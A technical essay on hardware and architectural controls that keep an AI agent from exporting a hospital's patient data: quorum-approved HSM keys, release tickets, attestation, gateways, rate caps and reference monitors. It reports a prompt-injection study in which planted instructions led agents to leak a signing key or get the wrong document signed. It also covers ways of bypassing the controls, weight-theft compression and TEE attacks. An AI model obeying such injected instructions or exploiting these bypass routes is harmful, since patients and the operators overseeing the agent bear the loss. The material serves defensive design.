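An approval has no effect until something about the export depends on it. One way to create that dependence is envelope encryption, which encrypts the data with one key and then protects that key with another. The university's request would go as follows:

1. A component outside the agent's control freezes the table and encrypts it with a new 32-byte data key.
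2. The HSM takes charge of the data key, and the component deletes its own copy.
3. The hospital sends the encrypted 8 GB to the university, which can't read it.
4. The approvers review a manifest that identifies this table, this data key and this recipient.
5. After three approvals, the HSM encrypts the data key with the university's public key and releases it. The university recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the table.

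The transfer of the encrypted data can run while the approvers are still reviewing the request, and the HSM handles a 32-byte data key instead of 8 GB of data. If the approvers refuse, the HSM destroys the key and the university cannot decrypt the data it received. Once the HSM releases the key, the hospital cannot take it back.

The arrangement works only if each export has its own data key. If a small extract and the full table shared a key, approving the extract would also unlock the table. The HSM never processes the table, so it can't check what the data key has encrypted. The hospital relies on the encrypting component to use the key once, on the approved copy, and then erase it. Sambrook and Sovio use a small version of envelope encryption in their prototype, where the host computer generates the data key and the hardware protects it, but only a list of key labels is at stake. In an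 export gate with the same design, an intruder who read the host's memory at the right moment would get the data key without any approval. Envelope encryption also doesn't protect data that the agent already holds unencrypted.

Existing products support this unevenly. Securosys' *Authorization Policy* lets a customer require a quorum before a key can decrypt or unwrap, and can add a waiting period or a deadline. The rules can combine groups, so the hospital could require two doctors and one security officer. AWS CloudHSM does not support quorum approval for decryption, but the hospital could keep the data key inside the HSM, disable its use for decryption, and require a quorum to wrap it for the university. Changing a key's attributes can also require a quorum, which would prevent one user from turning decryption back on alone. However, the approval token in AWS's example has no field for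 a recipient. If tokens for wrapping have the same form, a dishonest requester could wrap the data key for someone else.

### Release tickets

The other way is to make the enforcement point require a release ticket, a short signed statement containing the manifest's hash, a serial number and an expiry time. Once the quorum has approved the manifest, the HSM signs the ticket with a key it uses only for tickets. The enforcement point holds only the public key. It checks the signature and expiry time, compares the manifest with the waiting data and the destination, and looks up the serial number in its list of used tickets. It adds the number to that list before opening the path; otherwise, two copies of one ticket could arrive together and release the data twice.

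Software publishers already work in a similar way. In Cryptera's *Code Signing using REST API, with manual Approval*, a developer submits the hash of a program, someone approves signing the hash, and the developer verifies the signature. A release ticket applies the same idea to data being exported.

Google Cloud says that validating the signature on an approval from its Access Approval service confirms that nobody has altered the approval, but that the customer must also decode it and compare it with the contents of the request. An enforcement point that skipped the comparison would accept a genuine approval for last month's extract attached to a request for today's full table.

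In the hospital example, the enforcement point checked the approvers' signatures itself. With a ticket, it checks only the HSM's signature, so the hospital can replace an approver without updating every enforcement point. However, security then depends entirely on the ticket key, and the HSM must tie each approval to one ticket. If the hospital protected the ticket key with a token that didn't specify the data to be signed, the requester could have a different ticket signed. In that case, the enforcement point should also require the three approvers' signatures on the manifest.

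An encrypted table stays unreadable even if it leaves through a cable that bypasses the gate, whereas a ticket protects only the paths where an enforcement point checks for one. However, a ticket can stop the file before the recipient has any copy of it. Since one signed manifest can authorise both, the hospital has little reason not to use both.

### Who can change the rule

A 3-of-5 rule offers little protection if one administrator can change it to 1-of-5. AWS says its CloudHSM service requires the current quorum of administrators to approve any change to that quorum, and its separate Multi-party approval service requires an approval team's consent to remove that team. Two administrators who could create users and reset passwords might also take over enough approvers' accounts to form an export quorum by themselves. The quorum for administration should therefore be at least as large as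 the one for exports.

On a Securosys HSM, each key has separate rules for using it, changing its policy, blocking it and unblocking it. If the customer leaves a rule empty, the operation needs no approval. If a key had a 3-of-5 rule for use but an empty rule for changes, anyone who could reach it could rewrite the rule for use and then use the key without approval. Separate rules are also useful in an emergency, because the hospital could let any one approver block the key but require three to unblock it.

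A device can count the keys used to approve an export, but it cannot verify how many people control them. According to Securosys' *Approvers*, an approver is just a key pair to the HSM and may be an automated process, and the approver decides where to keep the private key. If the hospital backed up three approvers' keys on one server, anyone who broke into that server would have a quorum. So would one person who collected three of Thales' USB keys and knew their PINs. The second premise is reasonably secure once the hospital keeps the approvers' keys apart and protects the rules as strictly as the exports, because an attacker then has to break the HSM itself or obtain three keys from three places.

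### When an agent makes the requests

Before AI agents, the callers of HSMs were mostly people or fixed programs. With an agent as the caller, the HSM becomes a confused deputy. As Sambrook and Sovio argue, the attacker now tries to persuade the agent to use the key instead of trying to read it.

Their experiment, introduced in the opening section, measured this directly. They gave three models three ordinary signing tasks and planted instructions with four aims in the material the models read. Four attempts at each combination made 144 trials. In 108 of these, the attacker wanted a signature on the wrong document. The unprotected version kept the key in the keystore and switched off only the surrounding checks, and 18 attacks succeeded. In the other 36 trials, the attacker wanted the key itself. The unprotected version kept it in an ordinary file, and the models gave it away eight times.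 These 26 successes make up the 18.1 percent. Keeping the key in the keystore prevented its theft, but attackers could still get the wrong document signed.

The protected version had five layers:

1. **Identity.** A registry lists the agents that may contact the keystore.
2. **Session.** Each conversation gets an encrypted token with an expiry time, a limit on the number of signatures, and the user's request word for word. The system fixes the request before the agent reads anything from outside.
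3. **Fixed rules.** A program checks the requested tool against a list, counts signatures, compares the document with any hash that the operator registered, and notes whether the session has touched outside content.
4. **Intent.** A second language model compares the user's request with the proposed action. Doubtful cases go to a person.
5. **Hardware.** The keystore signs and returns only the signature.

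The rate fell to zero with all five in place, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6 percent. The models also completed all 20 legitimate tasks they attempted. The zero is due more to the design than to the models' behaviour, because a document with the wrong hash always fails the comparison and a model can't hand over a key file that doesn't exist. The language-model filter adds nothing to that guarantee, since a plausible file name can get past it.

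The registered hash works because the operator commits to a document before the agent reads anything that could mislead it. Each new hash replaces the previous one, so a leftover commitment can't authorise a later file. Sambrook and Sovio suggest that the same principle would suit payments, with the operator fixing the amount and the recipient before the agent opens the invoice. The hospital could fix the table and the university's address in the same way.

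The evidence is weaker for the fallback that sends a request to a person when nobody has registered a hash. In a related experiment with poisoned tool descriptions, the filter approved all 132 of the requests that were eventually blocked, and they failed because nobody answered in time. The harness for legitimate tasks approved requests automatically, so no human judgement was involved there either. The results support the claim that requests without a registered hash reach a person, but they don't show that a busy approver would refuse the bad ones.

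The hardware evidence is also limited. Most of the work used SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates an HSM and has no tamper resistance. Sambrook and Sovio ran their integration tests successfully on one physical chip, an Infineon trusted platform module, but did not repeat the injection trials on it. They reason that the outcome would be the same because the deciding checks run outside the chip. That is persuasive for the hash comparison, but it also means the trials couldn't test protection against someone who attacks the device. The chip was also slow. When 20 agents made requests at once, 67 of 100 signing calls failed, nearly all because the session expired first. That would be a problem for a gate that used such a chip to sign every small transfer, but not for a hospital with a few bulk exports a month.

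The study warns against reusing keys, a risk that applies to any design in this section. The prototype can also connect its keystore to standard programs such as OpenSSH, which access the hardware directly and bypass every check in the first four layers. An agent that could run commands on a machine where such a program had access to the protected key could obtain signatures without passing those checks. Sambrook and Sovio therefore insist on separate keys for the two routes. The hospital's ticket key should likewise have only one use and one means of access.

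## Enforcement on devices and network links

A release ticket works only if some device blocks large transfers that arrive without one, and nobody who manages the hospital's computers should be able to disable the block. Several kinds of hardware can help, but each requires the hospital to trust something else and leaves some control with an administrator of the host, the computer that runs the gate or sends data through it.

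### Measured boot and attestation

A security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM) can record which software a computer started. The record is a 32-byte register that no program can overwrite. A program can only send the chip a hash, and the chip then computes

*R*′ = SHA-256(*R* ‖ *h*)

where *R* is the register's old value, *h* is the new hash, and ‖ means that the chip joins the two end to end. The register returns to a fixed value when the computer restarts. The first code to run, which comes from the manufacturer, hashes the next program and sends the hash to the TPM before starting it. That program does the same for its successor, and so on up to the gate's own software. A change to any program in the chain, or to their order, produces a different final value. Engineers call this procedure measured boot.

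The TPM uses that final value for attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. A checking server sends the gate a fresh random number, and the TPM signs the number together with the register, so an intruder can't replay an earlier statement. The server accepts the gate if the register matches the expected value. A TPM can also seal a key, releasing it only while the register holds a particular value. If the hospital seals the key for the outgoing connection, a gate that started with altered software can't open that connection.

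Secure boot refuses to start a program without an accepted signature, whereas measured boot only records what starts. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a European specification that calls for secure boot support on computers that host AI and prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine. An export gate should have both protections, since an intruder who logs in as root after startup doesn't need to alter the boot process.

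With measured boot, the hospital trusts the TPM's maker, the first code to run, and whoever keeps the list of expected values. An administrator of the host can still install different software, but the attestation then fails. If the administrator keeps the list, they can add the altered version to it, so changes to the list should need a quorum too. Attestation also doesn't detect an intruder who exploits a bug in a gate that is already running, because the register doesn't change.

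### Trusted execution environments

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts a running program's memory and prevents the operating system from reading it, even if an intruder controls the machine. The gate's policy code, which checks the approvals and issues the ticket, could run in a TEE on an otherwise ordinary server.

The policy code should receive its secret keys only after attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes this sequence for the company's Blackwell chips. Each chip contains a private signing key from the factory. An NVIDIA service checks a signed report from the chip, along with measurements from the main processor, against known good values. The protected environment receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after passing this check. An export gate could handle its ticket key the same way.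 NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at startup, so it has the same weakness as measured boot if an attacker exploits the software later.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* likewise lists hardware isolation and attestation among the guarantees a service provider must supply. Vendors are extending the idea from running a model to controlling where its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can go. Pogorelec (2026) reports on one such scheme, from the company OPAQUE, in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The scheme's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it doesn't show how the scheme performs on hardware.

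An administrator of the host can't read the policy code's memory, but every message to and from the TEE passes through the host. The administrator can delay messages, drop them or resend old ones. If the host supplies the time, setting the clock back an hour can make an expired approval valid again. If the host stores the list of used tickets, restoring an old copy lets someone use a ticket twice. The gate therefore needs a clock and a counter that the host doesn't control. More fundamentally, the TEE doesn't control the network cable. If the host has its own outgoing connection, it can send the data without going through the policy code, so a separate device has to block unapproved exports.

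TEEs are also weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each required physical access to fit a small circuit between the processor and its memory, using parts that cost between about $50 and $1,000. The processors' memory encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, and it did not protect against someone replaying old contents. The attackers could therefore learn or alter what the TEE was supposed to protect. WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered keys that sign attestations, which an attacker can use to produce a valid attestation for software that is not running in a TEE.

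Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable state attackers, lists that exclusion as a gap in commercial AI chips. For the hospital, these attacks are a greater risk from a technician with a key to the server room than from a remote intruder or an agent. Locking the room isn't quite enough, because an attacker could extract a signing key from a server they bought themselves. The checking server should accept attestations only from machines the hospital has registered.

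### Gateways that check tickets

A data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system, can block unapproved transfers. The host passes its outgoing data to the card, and a program on the card decides what to forward. Alternatively, the hospital can use a separate gateway with one cable to the internal network and another to the outside. With either device, small transfers go through, subject to the usual limits, but a large one waits until the device has verified a release ticket.

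A device can't finish computing a file's hash to compare with the ticket until it has seen the last byte. A gateway with enough storage can hold all 8 GB and compute the hash before sending anything. A card with little storage has to check the data in pieces. The component that freezes the table can divide it into 2,000 pieces of 4 MB and list their hashes in 64 kB. The manifest then includes a hash of the list. The card checks the list against the manifest, and each piece against the list before forwarding it. If someone swaps the data halfway through, the card stops at the first wrong piece, having sent only approved data.

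If the host encrypts the table for the university before handing it over, the bytes no longer match the hashes of the original. The hospital can have the manifest cover the encrypted file or let the gateway make the encrypted connection itself. A gateway that makes the connection can also check the university's digital certificate, which is better evidence of identity than a network address.

With either device, the hospital must trust the maker, the firmware and the public key stored inside. A host administrator still chooses which data to submit. If the device is a card, the administrator may also be able to install new firmware on it from the host, unless the hospital has disabled this. A separate gateway with its own administrators avoids the firmware risk. Neither device can stop someone from connecting the host to another network.

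Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) encountered the same problem in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* when they tested limits on traffic between AI chips. Outside inspectors could use such limits to confirm that a company was running models and not training new ones. In their protocol, the company has to attest that the monitor covers every link between its machines and that nobody has altered the readings. Hardware such as a TPM can provide evidence about the readings, but a signature can't reveal an unmonitored cable, so someone has to inspect the room.

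AI data centres already use suitable cards. Albertson (2026) reports in *AI networking adds security* that Nvidia's Scale-In uses the company's BlueField-4 hardware to secure large installations for AI agents. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a 2026 prototype by Amodo that limits bandwidth with DPUs. An export gate would need more than a bandwidth limit, because its card would have to verify tickets and compare them with the data.

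### One-way links

A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in a single direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The sensor can't emit light, so no command can reverse the flow. Most internet transfers need the receiver to acknowledge what has arrived, but a diode can't carry the acknowledgement back. A program on the sending side has to provide it instead. The program also has to add spare data for correcting errors, because it can't detect whether anything was lost.

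An inbound diode could bring software updates and medical guidelines to the hospital's agent without letting anything out along the same fibre. The agent couldn't search the web through it, because every search sends words to an outside server. An outbound diode protects the gate from attackers on the internet, who can't send it commands along that fibre, but it doesn't limit how much data leaves. If the hospital placed one after the gate, it would have to encrypt the table in advance, because a live encrypted connection needs replies. The university would also have to confirm receipt some other way.

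The hospital trusts whoever built and installed the diode. An administrator can't change the diode's direction from a keyboard, but can send anything in the permitted direction. Someone with access to the room can also bypass the diode by laying another cable.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data diodes for facilities that run trained AI models and must withstand the most advanced state attackers. According to the report, proven technologies are enough to build such facilities today, but limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. The report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A hospital that exchanges letters with dozens of clinics every day could use diodes on a few paths at most.

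### Fixed rate caps

A rate cap is a fixed upper limit on how much data a link can carry in a given time. In its strongest form, the limit comes from the equipment itself, such as a port that cannot signal faster than 10 Mbit/s. Sending *M* bytes over a link with a cap of *C* bits per second takes at least

*T* = 8*M* / *C*

seconds. For a 1 TB file and a 10 Mbit/s cap, *T* is 8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

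The cap works without identifying the data being sent. Rinberg and colleagues explain in their compression study that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB of data, whatever method they used. Splitting, disguising or encrypting a file doesn't change how long its bytes take to send.

Many rate limits are software settings. *SNAS* (2026) describes one for sandboxes, closed environments in which a provider runs programs it doesn't trust. A small program in the operating system's kernel looks up the permitted rate for each packet and stamps the packet with the earliest time it may leave. The operator can set a different limit for each machine, but anyone who controls the kernel could raise it. Similarly, the strength of a cap that is only a setting on a network switch depends on who can log in to the switch. An administrator of a host with a physically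 slow port has to replace equipment to go faster.

The cap also has to be on a link that all the machines share. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and leaks one ten-thousandth of a model from each. If every server had its own 10 Mbit/s cap, the attacker could extract a 1 TB model in 80 seconds.

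Speed caps suit large assets whose normal outputs are small. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years to transfer at 5 kbit/s. The hospital's table would take 148 days at that rate, and less than two hours at 10 Mbit/s. To limit the agent to 200 MB a day by speed alone, the hospital would need a cap of about 18.5 kbit/s. A 300 MB scan would then take 36 hours to reach another hospital.

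### Compression and the margin it requires

If a thief first compresses the data by a factor of *r*, the time falls to

*T* = 8*M* / (*r* × *C*)

| Cap | 1 TB uncompressed | Compressed 4-fold | Compressed 14-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 16 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 6.6 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 231 days | 66 days |

The last column reflects a finding from January 2026. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) observed that ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs efficiently, but a thief doesn't need that and can repair the model after stealing it. Their method splits the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest pattern from a short list. It then does the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds the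 weights and trains the damaged model for a while to restore its abilities.

Brown and colleagues tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they reduced to 1.15 bits per parameter. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. After the repair, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 1.6 percent lower than before compression. The repair used a billion tokens (pieces of words), about 0.01 percent of the model's original training data.

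There is less evidence for larger models. After a much shorter repair, a model with 7 billion parameters compressed to 1.52 bits per parameter scored 48.5 on the same test, compared with 34.0 for a standard compression method. Brown and colleagues also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and did not report how well a repaired model performed. If they are right, 1 TB of weights could pass through a 10 Mbit/s cap in 83 minutes.

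Compression also gives the defender less time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of discovering it on any day, so the probability that it finishes undetected is (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *T* is the length of the transfer in days. If *p* is 5 percent and the cap is 1 Mbit/s, a thief who sends 1 TB uncompressed has less than a 1 percent chance of finishing undetected. With 14-fold compression, the chance rises to about 71 percent. To make the transfer take 90 days, an organisation would set the cap at about 1 Mbit/s if it ignored compression, but at about 73 kbit/s if it allowed for 14-fold compression.

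A thief who can't exceed the cap can still send stolen data within it, for instance by hiding pieces of a model in its answers to customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking those answers on separate, trusted servers. A language model picks each token partly at random, but a server that knows the random seed can recompute which tokens the model should have chosen and flag answers that differ too much. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the share of traffic usable for smuggling to below 0.5 percent. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200.

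The method can't detect a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the trusted copy would produce the same answer. It also helps little with the hospital's letters, which often depend on what a doctor typed and have no single correct version to recompute.

### The SL5 draft

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines several of these devices. Version 0.1, from March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. At that level, a developer could plausibly withstand an operation by a thousand experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

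The draft places model weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks that each occupy a single building. The enclaves are part of a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits the outgoing bandwidth of each enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile even if nobody noticed the attempt. Developers can save bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out the answer.

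Any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, with physical safeguards. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough to replace the media. The draft requires the links it does allow between sites to use two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. An export gate could also use two gateways in series from different suppliers.

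The draft also includes a dual authorisation rule, under which two authorised people must approve sensitive operations. For operations on weights, at least one must come from the group with the strictest background checks. A developer can enforce the rule by splitting secret keys between people or by using an approval workflow. The workflow could be ordinary software, with the same weaknesses as AWS's approval application. The draft keeps dual authorisation separate from the cap and doesn't describe a device that lifts the cap once two people have agreed.

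The draft requires hardware-enforced separation between the AI chip and the server around it. The chip must block the server from reading protected memory, and even an administrator with full privileges must not be able to override this. Current products don't fully meet the requirement. According to the draft, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's main processor.

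Thiergart and colleagues say the cap depends on models being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for other controls where this is not the case. By the hospital's arithmetic, a patient table is one such case. The draft does not settle the bandwidth thresholds, which would depend on the model's size and the likely attacker. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that try to copy themselves out among the risks and expect defences against states to address much of this risk, but the draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI.

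A hospital is more likely to face criminals and dishonest employees than a billion-dollar state operation. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) addresses that level of threat with 262 controls, which RAND expects organisations could introduce in six to 12 months. This report, too, concerns model weights, so a hospital would have to adapt the controls.

### What AI developers have said

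In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier of protection under its safety policy. The announcement included preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold model weights, and two-party authorisation for access to the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite the bandwidth limits as an example already in use. An outsider would need to know the permitted rate, and whether hardware or software enforces it, to judge how long the limits would delay a thief.

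Developers also contributed to the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but state that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing the contents. Their inclusion is evidence that the companies are interested in hardware caps, but it does not show that either has committed to installing them.

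### Combining a cap with approvals

A cap on a link's transfer rate requires no human judgement, so persuading or bribing an approver doesn't raise it. But the cap also delays legitimate transfers. In tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, a limit of 1 MB/s between machines left enough room for generating text, images and video, but loading the model at the start exceeded it. Requiring approval instead can allow that kind of exception, but the control then depends on the people who give the approval.

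The hospital can use both, on separate lines. The everyday line could have a physical cap of 100 kbit/s, about five times the average rate of normal traffic. If every counter in the gate failed, the agent could send at most 45 MB an hour, or about 11,000 full records before compression, while staff looked for the fault. This limit is cruder than a cumulative budget, but it doesn't depend on the gate's software. A second, faster line would stay off until the gateway had verified a ticket, then carry the approved table and switch off again.

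If the hospital considers even a switchable line too risky, it can follow the SL5 draft and send bulk exports on an encrypted disk. A disk that can hold an approved extract can usually hold the full table, so the quorum should control the disk's encryption key, and the gate should check the contents before the disk leaves the building.

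## Software routes around the gate

The gateway stops a large transfer that lacks a ticket, but only if the transfer passes through it. The third premise is that data cannot leave by any other route. Bypassing the gate is a different problem from getting through it by splitting an export, breaking into the processor that runs the gate, falsifying what the approvers see on screen or impersonating an approver.

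### The reference monitor

In a study for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, examined the threat from someone who has a legitimate account on a shared computer and uses it to reach data they have no right to see. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions is in much the same position, because its credentials are valid. Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what is allowed. It has three requirements:

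1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system calls it every time, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The HSM and the gateway mainly address tampering. Security engineers call the second requirement complete mediation, and the third premise applies it to exports. The requirement covers start-up, repairs and crash recovery as well as normal operation.

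Anderson described a computer of the time, the HIS 635, that failed this requirement. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the hardware check suspended. The operating system had at least 200,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check completely, and several test attacks on it had succeeded.

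A strong lock on one network link has the same limitation. If *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the speeds, in bits per second, of all the outgoing paths that need no approval, a file of *M* bytes can leave in

*T* = 8*M* / (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + …)

seconds. If the only such path is the hospital's everyday line, capped at 100 kbit/s, the 8 GB table takes 7.4 days. One forgotten 10 Mbit/s connection cuts that to under two hours, and a better HSM would not make it any longer.

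Anderson also considered programs that must run without the check. These become part of the security apparatus, so they must be as tamper-resistant and as thoroughly tested as the monitor. Few programs that a hospital might exempt from its gate would meet that standard.

### Data the agent can already read

An agent needs decrypted records to do work such as writing a referral letter. The decrypted text is then in temporary files, often in logs, and in the model's input, which may go to an outside company's servers. The HSM can withhold the key to a frozen export copy, but it has no control over these working copies.

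The hospital can limit what the agent reads. It can give the agent a query service instead of a login to the patient table. The service is a program that accepts a few kinds of question and returns only the answer. For a referral, the agent would receive one patient's record of 4 kB. If the hospital applies its limit of 40,000 different patients in 30 days to reading as well as sending, the agent can collect at most 160 MB of full records in that time, or 2 percent of the table. This restricts every route that starts with the agent, including those nobody has thought of, because the agent can't leak a record it has never received. The university's export can still work, since the agent only names the table and a component outside the agent's control makes the copy.

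In 1972, Anderson thought existing computers could run a secure query service but could not protect data from users who could write their own programs. He required the service to check every reference to the database, and its users to have no way to run other programs on the computer. A hospital agent with a tool for running code on the database server would violate the second condition, however narrow its other permissions were. The people who build and maintain the service also have to be trustworthy, because one of them could leave a hidden way past its checks.

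The main drawback is inflexibility. Staff have to write and maintain each kind of question, and the agent can't ask one they did not foresee. A doctor who wants an unusual comparison across the whole table has to go to an analyst or wait for a new query. The service must also guard against a series of permitted questions whose answers together identify a patient.

### Tools with their own connections

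An agent that can read records and also use email, web search or a shared calendar has several possible ways to send data out. Some of these tools run on a supplier's server with their own network connections and passwords, so their traffic may never pass through the hospital's gateway.

The hospital can run the tools on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. It can also restrict the agent to a fixed list of tools, as in the prototype by Sambrook and Sovio. In that prototype, the operator registers the permitted tools and input types in advance, and the agent has no part in writing the list.

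A list of tool names isn't enough if someone can change what a name refers to. Sambrook and Sovio cite MCPoison, a vulnerability in a code editor that asked its user to approve a tool configuration once and from then on checked only its name. An attacker could alter the configuration without triggering a new request for approval. The hospital could store a hash of each tool's program and settings, so that an altered tool would no longer match the list. Every routine update would then need approval too, and the hash would not detect a change on a supplier's own server.

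Permitted tools can also combine into a route that nobody meant to permit. The agent may be allowed to save notes in a shared folder, while another program is allowed to synchronise that folder with a contractor. Each step passes its own check, but together they send the notes outside. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and report that current AI chips lack mechanisms to prevent it. One approach they consider promising is to run only programs verified both individually and in combination, although this may make the software more complicated. The hospital could manage that for a few tools, but the work grows quickly, since four tools form six pairs and 20 tools form 190.

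### Copies made inside cloud services

If the hospital keeps the patient table in a cloud database, the data can leave without crossing any of the hospital's cables. Cloud services commonly let an account holder share a dataset with another customer or copy it to another region. A person or agent with the right permission sends an instruction of perhaps 1 kB, and the provider copies 8 GB between its own machines. Even at 100 kbit/s, the instruction passes through the hospital's gateway in less than a tenth of a second. The rate cap and the ticket don't stop the copy, because they control only the hospital's link and the table never crosses it.

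No device in the hospital's building can block this route by watching traffic, because the copying happens in the provider's cloud. The check has to be in the provider's permission system. The hospital can deny the agent's account any right to share, copy or export data, and let only a separate account make exceptions. However, the provider runs the software that enforces these settings, and the hospital's cloud administrator can change them.

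Encrypting the table with a key from the hospital's HSM helps if another customer receives only the encrypted copy. But a live database has to decrypt records all day, and the encryption gives no protection if the provider's service decrypts the table before sharing it. The hospital can remove this route by keeping the full table on its own servers and only small extracts in the cloud, though it then has to buy and maintain those servers.

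Anderson warned that a malicious user who controlled one machine in an early computer network might compromise the whole network, because other computers would accept that machine's messages as valid on the doubtful assumption that it was secure. A hospital that links its database to a dozen suppliers similarly depends on the security of every one of them.

### Credentials that work without the agent

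If the agent's database password works from any computer, someone who obtains it can copy the table without going through the agent. Old reporting programs and outside contractors may have their own passwords, which create the same risk.

Some organisations try to protect an agent's credentials with containers, isolated environments that receive a secret only when a program starts. Sambrook and Sovio point out that this has the same weakness as a software vault, because the secret still enters ordinary memory. An attacker has no password to steal if the database accepts only logins signed by a key that never leaves a TPM or HSM on a registered machine.

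Tying the agent's login to a chip doesn't prevent misuse on the registered machine, where any program with access to the chip may be able to log in. If the chip fails, the agent has to stop work until staff register a replacement. Anderson's reference monitor depends on the system having already identified every user correctly, so the hospital has to solve identification separately for each contractor and old program, as well as for the agent.

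### Changes to the rules

The quorum that protects the HSM's rules also has to cover the gate's limits, its list of approvers and its firmware. To know whether someone can export the table, the hospital has to check whether they can change the rule that forbids it, whether they can change who may change that rule, and so on. This chain of permissions should end with a quorum or a physical barrier, because if it ends with one person and a password, that person controls the gate.

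The gateway can enforce this for firmware by rejecting any version that the quorum has not signed or that is older than the installed one. This can delay urgent security fixes. If a supplier publishes one on a Friday evening, the gateway keeps a known flaw until three approvers have signed the update. In the meantime, any one approver should be able to shut the gate.

The gate also has to apply changes to the list of approvers immediately. If it checks the list only once a day, someone the hospital dismisses at noon can still approve exports that afternoon. Checking the current list for every request prevents this and adds almost no work when there are only a few bulk exports a month.

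### Emergency overrides and backups

The hospital may need to send records when the approvers are unreachable. Under the NIST guidance reproduced in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, organisations should consider the risk of requiring two people's approval when public safety depends on an immediate response.

An emergency override can raise one limit and leave the other checks in place. Suppose a fire forces the hospital to move 600 patients to another site. Their records total only 2.4 MB, but the gate might still hold them, because a site that had never received data would have a limit of ten patients. An emergency switch could raise that limit to 5,000 patients, 0.25 percent of the table, and then lock until the quorum had reviewed its use. A master password that suspended all checks would expose another 1,995,000 patients without helping the evacuation. The switch should be a physical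 one that the agent can't operate, and the gateway should enforce the new limit. Even then, one person could release 5,000 records without anyone else's consent, and a larger disaster might need more.

A backup program is a bigger exception, because it may read the whole table every night and send it to another company. By Anderson's rule it is part of the security apparatus, yet commercial backup software is usually too large for a hospital to check completely. The hospital does not have to trust the program as much if it encrypts the table first. The HSM would allow encryption at any time but require three approvals for decryption, so the backup company would store only data it could not read.

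After a crash, however, doctors might have to wait while staff find three approvers in the middle of the night. The hospital would also need a second HSM with the same key at another site, because losing the only copy of the key would make every backup useless. Staff have to protect test restorations too, since each one creates a new readable copy of the table.

### The hospital's inventory

Anderson represented permissions as a matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. The hospital could use the rows for everyone and everything that can read the patient table, and the columns for each way data can leave its buildings and cloud accounts. With 20 readers and 15 ways out, the hospital would have 300 combinations to block, guard or knowingly accept. A query service might cut the number of readers with direct access to four, leaving 60 combinations.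 Those four would be the service itself, the component that prepares exports, the backup program and the database administrators.

| What the hospital has to list | Measure against the route | Mainly hardware or architecture |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's temporary files and logs, and the company that hosts the model | A query service that returns one record at a time | Architecture |
| Every tool, the server it runs on and its connections | A single exit through the gateway, and a fixed list of tools | Both |
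| Cloud accounts that hold patient data, and everyone who can share it | The full table kept on site | Architecture |
| Every login to the database, including those of contractors and old programs | Keys that work only on registered machines | Hardware |
| Everyone who can change limits, approvers or firmware | The export quorum for every change | Hardware |
| Backups and recovery sites | Encryption, with a quorum to decrypt | Hardware |
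| Emergency switches and master passwords | A physical switch with a limit on patients | Hardware |
| Test databases and extracts on staff computers | Invented records for tests, and deletion of old extracts | Architecture |

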